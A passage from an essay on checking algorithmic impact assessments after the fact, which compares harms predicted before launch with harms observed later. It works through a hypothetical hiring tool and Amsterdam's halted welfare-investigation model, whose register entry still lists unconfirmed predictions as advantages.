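A third kind of study could start from existing files. Before launch, the assessor records each predicted harm, who it would affect, and how likely it is with the planned safeguards. A year later, someone who hasn't seen the predictions uses complaints, logs and interviews to list the harms that occurred, and a third person compares the two lists. Suppose the hiring tool's file lists 12 predicted harms and the later list contains 8, of which 5 were in the file. The team can then look into why the assessor missed the other 3.

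The 7 predicted harms that were not observed are harder to interpret. The safeguards may have worked, the predictions may have been wrong, or the harms may have occurred without anyone noticing. Probabilities help if there are many files. Across 100 harms that assessors rated as 20% likely, about 20 should occur. If follow-up finds only 2, the assessors are too pessimistic or the follow-up is missing most of the harms, and a closer look at a few cases could show which. The studies of harm-finding workshops lack this kind of follow-up.

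Amsterdam's files allow a small version of this comparison. The city predicted fewer investigations, but the journalists found that the number rose. The city also predicted in the public register that the model would treat groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, which the pilot could not confirm. As of September 2025, nearly two years after the alderman stopped the pilot, the Dutch Algorithm Register entry marked the model as out of use but still listed both predictions as advantages.
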